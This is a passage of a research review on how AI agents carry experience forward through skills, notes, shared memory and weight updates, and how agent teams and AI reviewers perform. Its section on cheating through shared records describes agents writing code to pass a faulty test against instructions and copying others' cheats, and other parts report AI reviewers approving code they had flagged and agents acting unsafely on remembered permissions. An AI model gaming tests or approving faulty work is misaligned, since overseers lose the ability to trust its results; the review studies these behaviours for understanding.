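Written guidance helps much more when it covers something the model can't find in the material it is working with. AI companies call a folder of instructions for one kind of task a "skill". The folder sometimes includes scripts and examples, and an agent opens it when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted the tasks with and without skills that human experts had prepared, normally three times each way, and a program checked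 the results. Each skill had to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer.

With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well training already covers each field. The benchmark somewhat overstates the benefit of skills, because its makers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, a few pages of expert advice can evidently make up for a good deal of missing training.

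In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before attempting the task, and it scored between 8.1 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the instructions they had written, some spent effort on writing them instead of working on the task, and some instructions were wrong but stated confidently. The drop was only 1.3 points in the benchmark's first version, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on agent skills.

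These agents wrote their instructions before attempting anything, so they had no experience to record. Their results therefore don't rule out that agents can learn from experience by taking notes. Models may do better when they have good material to work from. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a library of skills drawn from existing code. The library improved results in 57 of 72 comparisons, and each model's average score rose by 2.3 to 7.4 points.

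Even a good skill helps only if the agent has it when it is needed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills help less when an agent has to pick the useful ones out from irrelevant ones, some drawn from a collection of 34,000. According to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), skills can also fail because an agent follows them too rigidly or because the task requires it to rethink the problem.

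Patel's editors learn one person's taste, which none of this quite captures. Huang, Du and Lan (2026) came closer in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, using two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They used 206 real sessions between 13 developers and coding agents. A model read four-fifths of each developer's sessions and wrote a file about that person's preferences, such as small changes over broad rewrites. Agents then redid the remaining sessions, while another model played the developer and a third scored the work.

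In the main comparison, the agents scored 65.3 out of 100 with no file, 67.6 with a file about the right developer, and 67.8 with a file about the wrong developer. A file that pooled everyone's sessions scored highest, at 68.4, and was the only one to beat having no file by a statistically significant margin. So the personal files may have helped a little, but apparently not by telling the agent about the developer. They were more useful when a developer's earlier sessions closely resembled the new task.

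This trial doesn't show that notes can't carry taste. The simulated developer had access only to the requests that the real one had typed, so it had no basis for faulting work that met them all. Some developers had also left very few sessions to learn from, whereas a video editor has months. But defenders of notes propose roughly this kind of agent, one with a file of preferences, in place of an experienced employee, and in this trial someone else's file worked just as well as the developer's own.

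### What programming has that other jobs lack

Code is unusual as a record because it is also the product. The computer does what the code specifies, so an agent that reads the code gets an accurate account of what the program does, though often not of why. A company's procedures, by contrast, can be badly wrong about how the company works, as Huising's chief executive discovered. Tests also reveal many coding mistakes in minutes, Git makes most of them easy to undo, and models have already trained on an enormous amount of public code.

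Mathematics written in a language that a computer can check shares nearly all these advantages. Computer chip design shares many of them if the simulation is good. Bookkeeping has thorough records and accounts that must balance, but the accounts still balance if someone records a dinner as office supplies. People who review contracts have all the documents in front of them, but may not find out for years that they missed something.

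Amodei makes a similar distinction. He told Patel that he was very confident about tasks with verifiable results, such as coding, and slightly less confident about planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He added that models were already applying much of what they had learned from verifiable tasks to the other kind.

For matters of taste, people can try to write a substitute for the missing test. The Anthropic engineer who built the later harness wanted Claude to design less bland web pages, and wrote four criteria, including originality. A separate copy of Claude scored each design against them, using examples the engineer had graded. The scores generally improved over 5 to 15 rounds and then levelled off, although the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality"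 had the side effect of pushing the designs toward one particular look.

When the engineer had Claude review working software in the same way, it found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, picked out the judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote the instructions. Patel could do this for an AI video editor, but he would have to notice and describe each lapse of taste himself, whereas by his account his human editors got good largely by noticing small things on their own.

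## Teams of AI agents organized like firms

While up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, others checked their work, much as one employee checks another's. The argument for notes can be extended to teams like this. A bank or a hospital gets dependable results from people who forget things, make mistakes and eventually leave, by dividing the work among them, having someone else review it, and keeping records. If an institution can be more reliable than anyone in it, perhaps a team of models can be too, without any of them learning on the job.

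*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, proposes to leave the individual agents as they are and get reliability from "redundancy and consensus". Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, draw more widely on research about organizations. They describe organizing agents that diagnose patients either by giving each agent a medical specialty and combining their opinions, or by assigning each agent one step of a fixed procedure. Specialists make it easier to pick the right expert for an unusual case, while a fixed procedure makes it easier to find the step that went wrong.

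Xian and colleagues also borrow from studies of organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. People in these organizations look for possible failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and prepare to recover from errors. In a crisis, the person who knows most decides, regardless of rank. For coding agents, such practices could include a rule that an agent must run its code before saving a change. Xian and colleagues warn that agents can't simply adopt a human organization's structure, partly because models are inconsistent in the roles they are given. Their paper offers analogies and proposals, so the evidence has to come from studies of how teams of agents perform.

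### Why a second opinion helps

Suppose three reviewers vote on whether to approve a payment, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same payment:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three reviewers each err on 10% of payments, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three always err on the same payments, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and the firm gains no accuracy by paying for more than one reviewer.

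Most groups are somewhere in between. A standard formula estimates how many independent reviewers a group is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, which makes them equivalent to only about ten independent voters.

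The formula measures how much information the votes carry, which is different from how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* shows that a large enough group will still get the right answer unless something its members share makes most of them wrong. The majority fails on cases that mislead most members at once, such as a forged invoice that would look genuine to anyone with their training. In such cases, adding reviewers of the same kind makes the wrong verdict more certain.

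### How often models make the same mistake

Different models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. A model that grades another's work will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

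Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in much newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On another set of 300 cases, the majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average judge.

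A group of models that votes can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Many agent teams consist of copies of a single model, which have even more in common. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models for quantities that people can only estimate. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two copies of the same model and 0.591 for two different models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been random and cancelled out, the reduction would have been at least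 74%. Debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but hardly any closer to the truth. The strongest models may do better, though Hossain and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it.

A team of copies of the same AI is a bit like one person answering the same question several times. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people.

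Human colleagues share mistakes too, in part because they learn from the same sources, as doctors do when they read the same textbooks. None of these studies gave the same questions to a human committee, so they don't show how much more often models share mistakes than people do. But colleagues with the same training come to differ because each learns different things at work. A nurse who has looked after patients with infected catheters may notice a risk that the surgeon overlooks. Copies of a model with fixed weights can differ only through chance and the text they receive. So the institutional argument seems to depend partly on learning on the job, which it says models can do without.

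### Reviewers that are different, and reviewers that are good

A company can get some of this variety by having a different model do the review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the model that wrote the work caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7%.

The reviewer also has to be good. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as both writers and reviewers of programs. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the share of programs that passed by 18.1 percentage points, while reviews by another copy of GPT-5.5 raised it by 12.9. Claude's drafts were better to begin with. Reviews by a second copy of Claude fixed three and broke three others, and reviews by GPT-5.5 made the drafts worse overall.

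Reviewers may also find a fault and let it through, as Claude did when Anthropic's engineer had it check working software. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave AI reviewers code changes that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model described a specific problem with how the code worked but approved it anyway, and in another 106 it approved the code without raising any concern. More independent reviewers might help when a reviewer misses the problem. When a reviewer does raise a concern, the harness could block the change until the concern is answered, although this would also hold up good changes when the concern is unfounded.

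### When dividing the work pays

Firms also divide work among specialists. Testing whether this helps agents requires giving a single agent as much computing as the whole team, which many studies haven't done. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies with 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them. Against single models with several attempts or an equal budget, the teams scored about four percentage points lower on average. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found a team 1.5 points ahead of one agent with the same number of model calls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

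*PACE* gives a reason for this. If all the agents have the same prompt, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Discussion may still help, but only by adding computation. Agents can gain information from each other only if they start with different evidence, and even then they have to pass it on and understand it.

Human firms need departments partly because nobody can read everything, but this is less of a problem for a model with a very large context window. Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that one agent matched or beat teams when both could do the same amount of thinking. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can no longer use the text in its window well.

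Teams outperform single agents in some fair comparisons. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six types of work, with matched computing. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, while single agents scored 34.9%. The team's agents could research different sources at the same time, and the coordinator combined their findings.

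In a planning task based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall, although the third could have done it all. Teams also did slightly worse in software engineering. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have improved a lot since then, so fewer tasks may now need a team.

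Researchers still disagree about some designs, such as the "mixture of agents", in which a model combines several drafts. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that this design gave the best results for the computing it used. But in an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, it did no better than repeated attempts by one model.

### How teams of agents fail

Many failures of AI agent teams resemble those in human offices. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyzed the work of seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking. They argued that better models would not prevent all of these failures, because even an organization of very capable people can fail badly if its structure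 is wrong.

Newer studies report similar problems. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents could consult a stronger model, but on software tasks they often ignored its advice when the system, rather than the agent, decided when to consult. Inadequate checking was also still common. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one team in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which later agents made a confident forecast without checking that earlier agents had found any real evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) adds that failed runs often finish without an error message, so a user may not know that anything went wrong.

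In a study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams of agents failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. The study's more alarming figures, that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator, estimate how much extra work poor coordination caused. A coordinator that checks the work does seem to help, though by much less than these larger figures suggest.

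### Cheating that spreads through shared records

A firm's records show newcomers how people there work, including any rules they break. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what agents pick up from such records in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code written to get round a particular test. An agent that could not complete the task honestly was supposed to stop and explain why. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

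Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's latest program and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was still empty. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said the system would accept any program that passed the tests the agents could see. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

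The models' weights were the same throughout, so a few lines of shared text caused the entire difference. Defenders of notes rely on agents learning how a workplace does things in context, and here the agents learned very effectively that way.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. The share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see in the record how to cheat, and 34% did so even though nearly all the earlier cheats were marked as rejected.

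Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. A cheat also shows them a way to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, which seems the obvious next step.

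The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the programs that six neighbors had written in the previous round, but not whether the system had accepted them. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread this way.

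Warnings worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes passed on little of the bad habit, and they might pass on just as little of a good one.

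Psychologists have found similar results in people. Vaid cites Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity and later studies of littering and disorder, in which people were more likely to break a rule after seeing signs that others had broken it. Like the junior doctor who copied a senior colleague's way of inserting catheters, the agents knew the written rule but followed the example they saw.

Employees would probably vary more than these agents did. Some would refuse to cheat and some would complain to a manager, whereas copies of one model tend to respond alike. This similarity can help a company that picks an honest model, because it gets the same honesty in every copy. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A company would still need to test the model on the company's own work, because in another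 study Vaid mentions, an older Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What an institution has besides its files

An accountant who signs false accounts can lose her license, so she has a reason to check them even if nobody is watching. An AI agent has no license to lose, and responsibility for its mistakes falls on the people and companies that build and use it. Xian and colleagues point out that the design of a team affects which person or company is responsible. For example, if a software company supplies its own agent to operate its product, that company can answer for the agent's errors. This may be a reasonable substitute for an agent's own sense of responsibility, but only if someone who stands to lose from mistakes keeps checking the work.

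Incentives are harder to reproduce. The nearest thing to pay is the reward a model receives in training, which works by changing the weights. While the model is in use, a promise or a threat is only more text for it to process. Such text can have some influence. Xian and colleagues cite research in which offering models a tip affected their behavior. But most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after learning that the cheater had been penalized.

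A harness could give agents something like a reputation by recording how often each one is right. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, to learn how accurate they are and which ones make the same mistakes. Such records help a company choose between models, but they help much less with copies of the same model, because a careless copy's replacement has the same weights.

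Institutions also need staff who notice when a rule no longer makes sense. Claude's reports of the faulty test suggest that some models can already do this, but someone has to act on the reports. Vaid cites a case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which agents told their group about a cheat but could not stop it. A company could let an agent hold suspicious work until someone has checked it, much as nurses in Michigan could stop a doctor. Agents are less likely to notice a rule that goes out of date slowly, because no single session shows the change.

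Teams of agents do have advantages that no human firm can match. Xian and colleagues observe that any number of agents can share one long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent among people. If an agent learns that the carrier ignores its online form, every other agent can have that note at the start of its next task. A new agent also starts with the same training and instructions as all the others, while a human recruit may take months to settle in and learns partly from whoever sits nearby. Experience probably faded at Lockheed during slack periods, but agents' notes don't. A company can also try out a new procedure on hundreds of copies before adopting it.

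Shared memory spreads mistakes just as quickly, so a company has to control what goes into it. Vaid recommends that the system accept a program only after it has passed hidden tests, so that agents can't write code just to pass them. This should be fairly easy for programs. For sales reports or interview clips, a company would first have to work out what a hidden test should check.

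## Notes compared with weight updates

The agents in Vaid's experiments picked up a habit from a few lines of shared text, without any change to their weights. But nobody trained the same agents on the same lines, so the experiments don't show whether agents learn more from text or from training. To compare the two, researchers have to give one model the same kind of experience both as text and through training, and then test it. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small models that take little compute to retrain.

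### Eight ways to carry experience forward

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. They took a small open model, Qwen3-8B, through a series of stages. After each one, they tested it on all the stages, including those it had not reached yet, to see what it had learned, what it had forgotten, and whether earlier learning helped with new material.

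Two of their eight methods keep the weights fixed and carry text forward:

- GEPA rewrites the instructions that the model reads before each task. A model reviews past attempts, proposes new wording, and keeps the versions that score best on a sample of questions.
- ACE keeps a playbook of short lessons, which a model adds to or prunes after reviewing its attempts.

Four methods change the weights:

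- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model questions with correct answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely.
- Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) also uses a copy of the model from the previous stage as a teacher. While the model learns the new material, training pulls it towards its teacher's answers, so that it doesn't stray far from what it knew.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question eight times, scores the answers, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely.
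- SDPO pairs a good answer from the model with a worse one and adjusts the weights to favor the good one.

Cartridges and in-place test-time training both try to compress experience. Cartridges leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a separate block of numbers to stand in for a long text. The model writes 8,192 questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the block until the model can answer from it. The block takes up as much of the context window as 2,048 tokens. In-place test-time training adjusts some of the model's layers as it reads an input, then resets them before the next one.

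### Four kinds of change

In the test of new subjects, the model learned to choose software tools, then to answer numerical questions about company finances, and then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE's score also fell during that stage. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

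This test puts text at a disadvantage in one respect, because GEPA and ACE each carried a single document from subject to subject. An accountant who takes up biology doesn't write over the finance notes, and a harness could likewise keep a file for each subject and load the right one. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so a rewrite that muddled the format instructions could look like lost knowledge.

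Harrington and colleagues found changed facts by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They tested the model on these and on 50 facts that had not changed. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

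Much of this damage disappeared in a cleaner version of the test, which gave credit for partly correct answers and left out the many edits that had changed only the formatting. In this version, SDFT kept the unchanged facts intact but didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO learned a little, both scoring about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

None of the eight methods let the model look up the current article when it got a question, though that is the obvious workaround for a changed fact and is what Otto would do. The Wikipedia results therefore help anyone who wants to train new facts into a model, but they are weak evidence that such training is necessary.

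A third test used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020. The model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its report. A single report is little help in predicting this, so the model could improve only by learning a faint pattern across hundreds of them. With SDFT, its accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to about 62%. With GEPA and ACE, its accuracy on later years fell, and GEPA's rewritten instructions mostly contained generic advice about financial analysis. The task is more like the skill a video editor builds over ten thousand cuts than a single fact such as a street address, so one would expect training to beat notes.

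The evidence for that is weak, though, because each year supplied only 50 test reports and few later years were left to test on towards the end of the series. Luck could explain much of the 62%. Changing the weights wasn't enough by itself, as GRPO also got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded lucky guesses.

In the last test, an agent's actions changed the environment it was working in. For example, it had to create a label in a copy of Gmail, rename it, and apply it to a particular email. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the small model's success from zero to 40%. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the small model learned from more than a thousand successful runs by a stronger model, while the playbook came from the larger model's own runs. The researchers also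 didn't set aside separate jobs for testing the playbook, so it may have contained lessons from the jobs it was tested on. Still, much of what the agent needed to know was how a website behaves, which a playbook can describe.

On this evidence, written lessons can be enough when someone can state what has changed. The case for training is stronger when a model has to keep several unrelated skills or learn a pattern nobody can put into words.

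### The same attempts, kept as text or trained on

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes more directly. The researchers gave another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings and let it learn only from its own attempts. In one version, the harness put transcripts of earlier successes into the context window. In another, the researchers used GRPO to train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original weights. A third version did both. They scored the model on each task before it learned from that task, so a higher score meant that earlier tasks had helped.

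| Success rate (%) | No learning | Weight updates | Past attempts as text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Using apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory measurements | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Text gave more than twice the average gain of weight updates, and combining the two added only a little more. This is some of the best evidence in favor of notes, although the text consisted of full transcripts, which nobody had to summarize. The other form of weight update tested, a kind of self-distillation, did slightly worse on average than no learning.

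Two details are less favorable to text. In the database series, which had 44 tasks, about twice as many as the other series, weight updates did as well as text. The best policy for choosing transcripts also stopped adding new ones once its allotted space was full, so the agent with fixed weights kept working from the same early successes and learned nothing further. The series were far too short to show whether text or weight updates would work better over a longer period.

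Agents with the transcripts also learned to skip checks. They looked up less and finished sooner, which was mostly good, but on the database tasks they increasingly submitted answers without testing them. Another task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. An agent with only transcripts asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted its work. An agent that had also received weight updates worked out the correct share, $29.75, and confirmed all three requests before submitting. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that training can correct bad habits that the transcripts encourage, though they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the better results.

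### A fact learned in one direction

A model can also use a fact more flexibly when the fact is in its context window. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts, which the model could not have seen before. One was that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*.

Suppose the training text always puts the director's name before the title. Training makes each word more likely to follow the words before it, so the model learns to produce the title after "Daphne Barrington", but it isn't trained to produce the name after the title. When someone asks who directed *A Journey Through Time*, the fine-tuned model gives another name from its training text. In the experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got almost none of these reversed questions right after ordinary fine-tuning,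 but nearly all of them right when the same facts were in its context window.

Fine-tuning did about as well once the researchers changed the training text. They put the facts in a model's context window, had it write out what followed from them, including the reversed sentences, and then trained on the original and added text together. In tests with a made-up hierarchy of animals and objects, this training often worked better than putting the facts in the context window. So weights can hold a fact in a usable form, but getting it there takes more preparation than feeding in the day's records.

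Text in the context window worked less well as the amount grew, because facts began to interfere with each other. For the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave the model only one document in eight. Newer models probably cope better with long texts. In a preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure, putting the material in the context window again worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially with few examples. This is evidence for using notes to teach procedures with rules, but not for using them to teach skills like playing the saxophone.

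### Notes that agents write for themselves

Long jobs produce too many transcripts for an agent to keep in view, so it has to decide what to write down. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this in six fields. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

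The researchers also ran each system without any memory of earlier questions, and measured how much of the possible improvement its memory brought:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with a notepad. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, gaining 9.4% against 6.2%. The best possible score may be more than any person could reach, so the three-quarters that the best system missed may not all be a failure to learn. But two of the three models did clearly worse when they had to choose what to write down.

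The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 sequences of five professional assignments, in which later assignments draw on what the agent found out in earlier ones. In one sequence, an engineer's assistant works out which bug fixes affect a company's chip, then needs that list to test the chip and write to customers. The agents kept their notes, and their weights stayed fixed. The best of them, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second try. The marking was strict, since one unmet requirement failed an assignment and a failed assignment ended the sequence. The pass rate also depends on what the agents could already do as well as what they learned, so it is better evidence of how hard such work still is than of how much notes help.

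Agents that learn through notes can also show a kind of forgetting. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash a block of tasks in which the user left out necessary information, so the agent had to ask for it. After GEPA rewrote the instructions, the agent asked in 29.8% of these tasks, up from around 5%. In the next block, users supplied everything and needless questions lowered the score, and GEPA rewrote the instructions again. When the researchers returned to the first kind of task, the agent asked in only 11.2% of cases, having lost most of its improvement.

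A person would probably have written one sentence to cover both blocks, saying to ask if something necessary is missing and otherwise proceed. The failure seems to be poor note-taking rather than a limit on what notes can hold. In another series, GEPA added new sections, kept the old ones, and showed no forgetting. In yet another, it condensed seven sections about databases into one, and a four-point gain on one of the databases disappeared.

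Keeping every note separate causes a different problem, because the agent has to find the right one. An agent that retrieved the most similar past lesson picked one from the wrong block about half the time, because the requests in both blocks were worded almost identically. Across all four series, the three methods that Chen and colleagues tried ended with average gains of just 1.4 to 3.7 points.

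Notes may also lose the circumstances that made a lesson true. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude models carried out harmless operations, such as deleting an old to-do file, and wrote notes about the permission they had received. The models then faced high-stakes tasks that contained a reason to check before acting. In all eight comparisons, the notes had a larger effect than raw transcripts of the same conversations on how often the models acted unsafely. A note may keep only the permission and omit that the user was talking about an old to-do file, which the transcript would show.

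Notes help most when the next task resembles the last. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), tips raised an agent's success rate by 12.3 points on one set of tasks from which they had been drawn. On some easy tasks that the agent had always completed without tips, they lowered its success rate to 94.4%. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) describes a sensible precaution, which is to measure on practice tasks whether an agent does better with a lesson than without it, instead of asking the model whether the lesson is useful.

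### Games that a model has to learn by playing

Models have recently become very good at learning within a session. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by playing. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

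A model can evidently learn something quite new without changing its weights during the task. The March scores did not prove that models can't learn from experience, since newer systems improved on them within eight months. But the improvement came from new models and better harnesses, so training had made the models better at learning in context. The gap between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much the setup matters.

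These games don't show what happens over months of work. A game responds to every move, and the player doesn't need to remember what a client disliked in the spring. A perfect score on *ARC-AGI-3* therefore doesn't resolve Patel's complaint about what models lose between sessions.

### Whether a large enough window could replace slow learning

*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that people may need long-term learning only because their working memory is so small. It holds about ten items, so people have to store everything else elsewhere. If their working memory never filled up in a lifetime, the paper argues, they might not need to move anything out of it. A model's context window is already far larger than a person's working memory, and it may keep growing.

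A career's worth of notes could plausibly fit in a model's context. At 1,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year for 40 years, the notes would total 10 million tokens, or about ten of today's large windows. But they would only summarize the career. In the post's example, a task uses about 500,000 tokens and leaves 1,000 tokens of permanent memories, so the window keeps one token for every 500 used. The rest survives only as documentation, which is no use unless the model searches for it. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the summary, which is where most of the models in *Continual Learning Bench* fell short.

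A model also has to be able to use what is in its context window. Harrington and colleagues found that on three-step jobs in Gmail, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 7% of the time with a window of a million tokens, while DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 30% of the time with a window about an eighth of that size. Both models are old, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small, so this shows only that a big window isn't sufficient.

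The claim about people is doubtful too, because the brain doesn't seem to wait for working memory to overflow before it learns. Andrew Lampinen (2026) points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that connections in the brain change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. According to the theory of fast and slow learning, consolidation also picks out what many experiences have in common. A larger context window would remove the need to make space, but the model would still have to find the common pattern, and find it again in each session unless it could write the pattern down.

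Lampinen, who also led the experiments on reversed facts, thinks the more important gap is in cumulative learning, where learning one thing makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster, and the new concept may also deepen their understanding of the earlier ones. Models can often learn a task in context, but he says there is no general method for carrying that learning into other contexts.

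The agents that Chen and colleagues tested sometimes misapplied what they had learned to new tasks. After two blocks of database tasks, GEPA's instructions were to explore before acting. The agent did this even on requests with missing information, which it had not yet practiced on, and its score on them fell 6.8 points below what it had been without notes.

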